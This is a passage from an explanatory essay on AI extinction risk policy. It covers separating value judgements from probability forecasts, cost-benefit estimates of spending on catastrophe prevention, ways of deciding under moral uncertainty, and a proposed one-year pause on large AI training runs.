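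Suppose Martha says extinction would not matter. She may share Victor's values, or she may share the supporter's values but expect the future to be miserable. The supporter can find out which by asking her whether extinction would matter if the future were going to be good. In the experiments on how bad people find extinction, a description of a very good future changed many people's answers.

The supporter should check that Martha has accepted the supposition. In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song gave people stories in which one choice would save five people but kill one. The stories specified the outcome of each choice, but how likely people thought those outcomes were still differed between cases like diverting a runaway trolley and cases like pushing a man in front of it. Martha may likewise hear about a happy future and assume, without saying so, that it won't last. The supporter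 should ask her how likely it is, in the story, that things go wrong later. If she says "very", she hasn't yet answered the question about value.

Another way to avoid the problem is to set the story somewhere she has no expectations about. Would it be a loss if people on a distant planet, whose descendants would certainly have had good lives, died out painlessly? Her answer won't depend on her gloom about Earth, but it also won't reflect any loyalty to her own species, so the question tests only whether she cares about the missing lives.

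The supporter should take the test too, with a bad future in place of a good one. If she would still want humanity to continue when nearly everyone born after 2100 would be wretched, she values something besides well-being. If she wouldn't, her estimate of the further loss depends on a forecast of how good future lives will be. On the total view, losing a trillion lives worth 1 unit each is a loss of 1,000 billion units. But if she thinks there is a 40% chance that those lives would instead be worth −1 each, the expected loss is 200 billion. Martha could dispute that 40% without challenging the supporter's values.

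### Words that describe and judge at once

Some of the words in these questions imply a value judgment. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", which would by itself help explain why the ratings moved in opposite directions. "Doom" and "flourishing" have the same problem. Someone who welcomes AI successors might deny that replacing all humans with happy machines would be doom.

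Putnam used words like these to argue against a strict dichotomy between facts and values. His main example was "cruel". A historian can explain a rebellion by saying that the king was cruel, but calling him cruel also criticises him. Defenders of the dichotomy say that we can split the word into a description, such as "causes great suffering", and a separate judgement that this is bad.

Putnam thought the meaning of "cruel" can't be split into a factual description and a value judgment. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. And someone who tempts a gifted young person into wasting her talent may be cruel even if the young person never suffers. We need to understand the moral outlook of the people who use the word to know which acts it covers.

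Putnam also argued that science depends on values of its own. Scientists prefer theories that are simple, coherent and plausible, and no experiment can show that they should. He reasoned that if all value judgements were merely subjective, scientific judgements would be too. Forecasters make a similar kind of judgement when they decide whether AI is more like earlier machines or more like a new species.

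Both arguments are strong, but they weaken the procedure less than they might seem to. Putnam rejected the view that every claim is either factual or evaluative and that only factual claims are open to reason. He did not object to distinguishing facts from values where that is useful. Preferring simple theories is also a different kind of value judgment from thinking that extinction would be bad, and a forecaster can rely on the first while keeping the second out of her estimate.

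We can ask about probabilities separately if we describe an event that people with opposed values would recognise in the same way. Benatar and Frick, for example, would agree on whether any member of *Homo sapiens* was alive in 2100. "Humanity is flourishing in 2100" doesn't meet this standard, because people with different values can disagree about what counts as flourishing. We could replace "flourishing" with long lives, good health and plenty of food, but people kept by machines as contented pets might have all of those, and we would still disagree about whether they were flourishing.

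Separating values from facts therefore works better for extinction than for existential catastrophe, because nobody can estimate the chance of losing humanity's prospects without some view of which prospects are worth having. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by defining catastrophe using specific levels of population and economic output, but their definition leaves out some futures that many people dread.

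### Warning signs

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Every fact you cite supports the policy you already wanted | Name the largest cost of your policy and the best evidence against it |
| Your probability moved after a purely moral argument | Return to the old number unless you have learned something about AI |
| Good news about AI's benefits made it seem safer | Estimate the risk again, using only evidence about the risk |
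| You share your side's forecast but can't explain it | Ask someone with your values and a different forecast to criticise it |
| An expert calls a risk "serious" or "negligible" | Ask for the probability, the threshold and how they treated doubtful cases |
| Someone says extinction wouldn't matter, then describes how awful life is | Stipulate a good future, check that they accept it, and ask again |
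| The question contains "doom" or "flourishing" | Replace the word with an event that both sides would recognise |

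## Choose a policy while the value disagreement remains

Two people can define their terms, check their answers for distortion and still disagree about values. Hugh, from the two-by-two grid, puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.12% and counts only people alive now. The woman in the bottom right, whom we can call Nina, shares his forecast but also counts a trillion future people. A one-year delay that removed a tenth of the risk would, by Hugh's count, lose about 61 million more lives than it saved, but by Nina's count it would save or make possible about 59 million more than it lost.

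A government has to choose a policy in the meantime, even if that policy is to let companies continue as they are. It can look for policies that Hugh and Nina both support, weigh their theories by how likely each is to be right, or leave the decision to bargaining and votes.

### Find a policy that both sides support

With this method, we adopt the policies that are worth their cost by each side's own standards. Measures against mass killing are a good place to start, since almost every view about extinction condemns the killing. If such a measure is worth paying for when we count only living people, Nina has even more reason to want it.

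Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make this case for the United States. They propose a package of prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research, and expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and think the package would lower the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes like this:

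1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe would kill an American with a probability of at least 5/9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
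4. The benefit might not arrive for ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

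In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates the best level of spending on AI risk alone. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the next ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations. If he also counts a future population the size of the present one, the figure rises to 29.5%.

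Jones acknowledges that his inputs are uncertain, so he ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was zero.

Hugh is in that third. With Jones's other baseline figures, a risk of 0.1%, or even 0.12%, is too small to justify any spending. If we count Nina's trillion future people, the same risk is well worth spending on. So Jones's result leads people with different values to agree on spending only if they think the risk is large enough.

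They also need to agree about what money can achieve. On Jones's baseline figures, $400 billion would remove about half a percent of the risk from AI. Shulman and Thornley expect their package to remove at least 5% of the risk it addresses, though they admit they lack the space to defend this fully. The AI portion costs up to $10 billion and, by their method, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. Even Hugh might accept that, since it is only a little over 1% of the 0.12% risk he sees.

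Both calculations involve value judgements, because they discount later benefits and measure how much a risk matters by what people will pay to avoid it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model to argue that a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. If that is right, a frightened public might be willing to pay less to prevent extinction as the danger grows.

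The method's strength is that nobody has to give up a value. The main objection is that it may leave the disputed policy undecided, because Hugh and Nina could both vote for more safety research and still disagree about a delay. Shulman and Thornley reply that a policy based on present people's interests would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that also gave enormous weight to future generations, because each additional measure has less risk left to remove. For example, if safer laboratories and better detection would each halve a 1% risk from an engineered disease, adopting one would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, and adding the other would remove only 0.25.

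That is plausible for measures that have similar effects. It is less convincing if safety research turns out to need time more than money, because the delay that Hugh and Nina can't agree on could then be the most important measure.

### Weigh the theories by credence

Suppose Hugh becomes unsure whether only living people count. He could act on whichever moral theory he finds most likely, but Greaves and Ord point out that someone torn between many theories might be only 10% confident in the most likely one. She could then choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another.

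MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend a different rule. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong a reason that theory gives us to choose it. For each option, we multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by our credence in that theory, then add up the results. We choose the option with the highest total. This rule treats uncertainty about morality much as the grid treated uncertainty about AI.

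If *p* is Hugh's credence in the total view, and the rest of his credence is in the view that only living people count, he should want the delay when:

*p* × 59 million > (1 − *p*) × 61 million

That is true when *p* is above about 51%. If a quadrillion people might live in the future instead of a trillion, the delay is worth about 120 billion lives on the total view, and the threshold falls to about 0.05%. Under the rule, Hugh should then delay even if he is 99.9% sure that only living people count.

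Greaves and Ord show that this happens quite generally. They analyse, among other choices, whether to take a risk that would benefit people alive now but make extinction more likely. As the number of possible future people grows, the rule comes to agree with the total view for anyone whose credence in that view is above zero. They say that rough calculations make it at least very plausible that real populations are large enough for this to happen.

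The answer depends on how we compare units across theories. Greaves and Ord give the example of a world of four people with an average well-being of 50 and a world of sixteen people with an average of 25. The smaller world is better by 25 units on the average view, while the larger one is better by 200 on the total view, since the totals are 200 and 400. Someone who gives each view half their credence might conclude that the larger world is better. But multiplying every number on the average view by a million wouldn't change which worlds are better on that view, or by what ratio, and the smaller world would then come out better when the two views are combined.

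Hugh's calculation assumes that saving a living person is worth the same on both theories. Greaves and Ord describe this as a natural way to compare them, since the theories seem to share an account of what makes a life good and differ only about whose lives count. But if saving a living person were worth a thousand times as much on the narrow view as on the other, the threshold in the quadrillion case would rise from 0.05% to about 34%, and Hugh can't use a forecast about AI to choose between these scales.

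Another method, variance voting, rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have an equal spread of values across the options (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, *Moral Uncertainty*, 2020). With only two options, Hugh should then follow whichever theory has more than half his credence, and the number of future people makes no difference. This stops the total view from dominating the decision, but it also gives equal influence to a theory on which the choice hardly matters and one with the same credence on which nearly everything is at stake.

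One strength of the weighing method is that it takes Hugh's doubts seriously. The main objection is fanaticism, meaning that a theory he thinks almost certainly false can determine his decision if the stakes are high enough under that theory. In the quadrillion case, he would have to accept what he is 99.9% sure is a net loss of 61 million lives. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take results like theirs as a reason to reject the method. A defender can correctly reply that tiny chances of enormous losses cause the same problem when the uncertainty is about facts, but this leaves the problem unsolved in both cases.

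The total view won't necessarily determine the result. Suppose a woman gives 10% credence to the total view, 30% to the view that only living people count, and 60% to a critical-level view on which a life improves the world only if it is worth more than 1.2 units. If a trillion future lives are worth 1 unit each, the rule implies that it would be better for humanity to end, because the loss those lives represent on the critical-level view, weighted by her credence, outweighs the value of survival on the other two theories.

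Greaves and Ord also leave out theories whose rankings are incomplete or cyclic. Some of the most promising versions of neutrality about new lives have incomplete rankings, so Greaves and Ord's result doesn't show what someone who takes those versions seriously should do.

If a government uses the rule, somebody also has to decide whose credences to use. Greaves and Ord suggest that their approach could also apply to groups whose members disagree. If a committee used its members' votes as credences in the quadrillion case, one supporter of the total view among 1,999 opponents would be almost enough to secure the delay, and the opponents could reasonably object that their votes had so little effect.

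### Bargain or vote

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament to deal with this problem. A person who is unsure about morality imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate over many decisions at once, and the person does what the delegates agree on.

If Hugh gives the total view 10% credence, it gets 10 of the 100 seats. Its delegates would lose every vote under simple majority voting, so in one version of the proposal, delegates bargain as if each side's chance of winning equaled its share of the seats. The ten delegates could then offer their support on pensions and hospitals, where less is at stake on their theory, in return for stricter rules on dangerous AI, but they couldn't win every vote by claiming that a quadrillion lives were at stake.

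The parliament limits fanaticism, but people can disagree about how the delegates would bargain. The result may depend on which decisions are on the agenda and what happens if the talks fail, and Hugh's credences don't determine either.

Real people can also make deals. A one-year delay that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile by Hugh's figures if the risk is above about 8%, and by Nina's if it is above about 0.06%. They could agree in advance to support a delay whenever an independent panel puts the risk above 1%. Hugh would sometimes have to accept a delay that he thought would lose too many lives, and Nina a launch that she thought was reckless. Each might prefer this to the chance of losing altogether. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, though, and whoever has more political power will probably move it toward the level they prefer.

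Shulman and Thornley recommend a compromise based on cost-benefit analysis. The government would fund every measure against catastrophe whose benefits to present citizens exceed its cost, and would also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and rebuild.

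People like Nina could try to persuade others to give more, but they would promise not to push the government, even in private, to go beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. Shulman and Thornley liken this to Parfit's example of a stranded hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue him only if she believes he will pay her when they reach town. Similarly, other citizens may refuse to work with people who worry about the distant future if they expect those people to impose heavy burdens on them later.

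That promise would require Nina to give up the delay, although by her own figures it is worth tens of millions of lives. Hugh calculates that a one-year delay adds about 0.76 percentage points to the average living person's risk of death. At $10 million a life, each American would have to value the delay's benefit to humanity's future at about $76,000 to offset that risk, far more than $5 a year.

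People can vote on a policy without calculating what humanity's future is worth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which defends the use of calculation in risk policy, concedes that "Politics do not form a subset of mathematics." People who lose a vote can accept the result without thinking the majority was right, and can try again at the next election.

The main objection is that a majority may decide for people who have no say. Nina's trillion future people can't vote, and most of the living people at risk are citizens of other countries. Giving future people a representative wouldn't be neutral, since Hugh denies that anyone loses by never existing.

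The interests of living people also conflict, because the old, the ill and the poor tend to gain most from an early launch. Healthy voters may misjudge what these people want. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

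### Who may impose a risk of death?

Even if a company is right that launching a superintelligent system would raise everyone's life expectancy, someone who never agreed to the launch can object, as Häggström does, that nobody asked them. An expected-value calculation doesn't account for this objection, because it adds up what happens to people regardless of who was entitled to decide.

A right never to face a risk without consenting to it would forbid driving. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, so an American's chance of dying that way over ten years is about 0.12%, the same as Hugh's forecast for AI. But most people endangered by traffic also benefit from the roads and can vote for governments that set speed limits, and a careless driver's victims can sue. An AI company could try to meet similar conditions by sharing the benefits widely and accepting public control, but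 it couldn't promise compensation for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

The value that economists put on a life doesn't amount to consent. What a person would pay to avoid a danger doesn't show that anyone else may expose her to it, even if they offer her that sum. If a developer had to pay every American $100,000 to accept a 1% risk of death, the bill would be $33 trillion, more than a year's American GDP.

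People who are ill can make a similar complaint about a delay. A man with a fatal disease never agreed to wait, and a government that forbids research that might have cured him does more than fail to help. But the disease would kill him, whereas the launch would kill the woman, and many people think killing someone is harder to justify than preventing a rescue. If they are right, the case for delay is stronger than a count of lives suggests, though we still wouldn't know how much stronger.

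Whatever the government does, some people will face a danger they didn't agree to, so it can't wait for unanimous consent. But it can give the people affected a say beforehand and refuse to let a company or a single country decide for everyone else. That refusal matters even when the company's figures are correct.

### A one-year delay

Bostrom describes one possible short delay, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Suppose the delay lasts a year, removes a tenth of the risk and results in 62 million deaths.

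| Procedure | If the risk is 20% | If the risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a policy both views support | Delay | No agreement on a delay, though both may support some safety research |
| Weigh the views by credence | Delay, whatever the credences | Delay if credence in the total view is above 51%, or above 0.05% with a quadrillion future people |
| Follow the deal to delay above 1% | Delay | Don't delay |
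| Hold a vote | Probably delay, if voters believe the forecast | Depends on how many voters care about future people |

At a 20% risk, Hugh and Nina would both want the delay, going by their own figures, so the government doesn't need to decide which of them is right about future people. It should put its effort into finding out whether the risk is that high and whether a delay would reduce it. *The AI Dilemma*, which extends an earlier model by Jones, finds that allowing for economic growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk, so it is also worth investigating how much people would lose by waiting.

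At 0.12%, the procedures give different answers, and choosing between them is partly a value judgement. Weighing by credence makes most sense for an undecided person working out how to vote, but it is a poor way to overrule people who have made up their minds. A government would do better to fund the research that both sides support, then put the delay to a vote or negotiate a rule like the 1% threshold.

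Whoever writes the agreement also needs to say how the delay ends. Bostrom warns that the people in charge might think "not today" each time the launch date arrives, or that healthy people with their own reasons to wait might have replaced them by then. Hugh would have more reason to accept a one-year delay if any extension required new evidence of danger and another vote.
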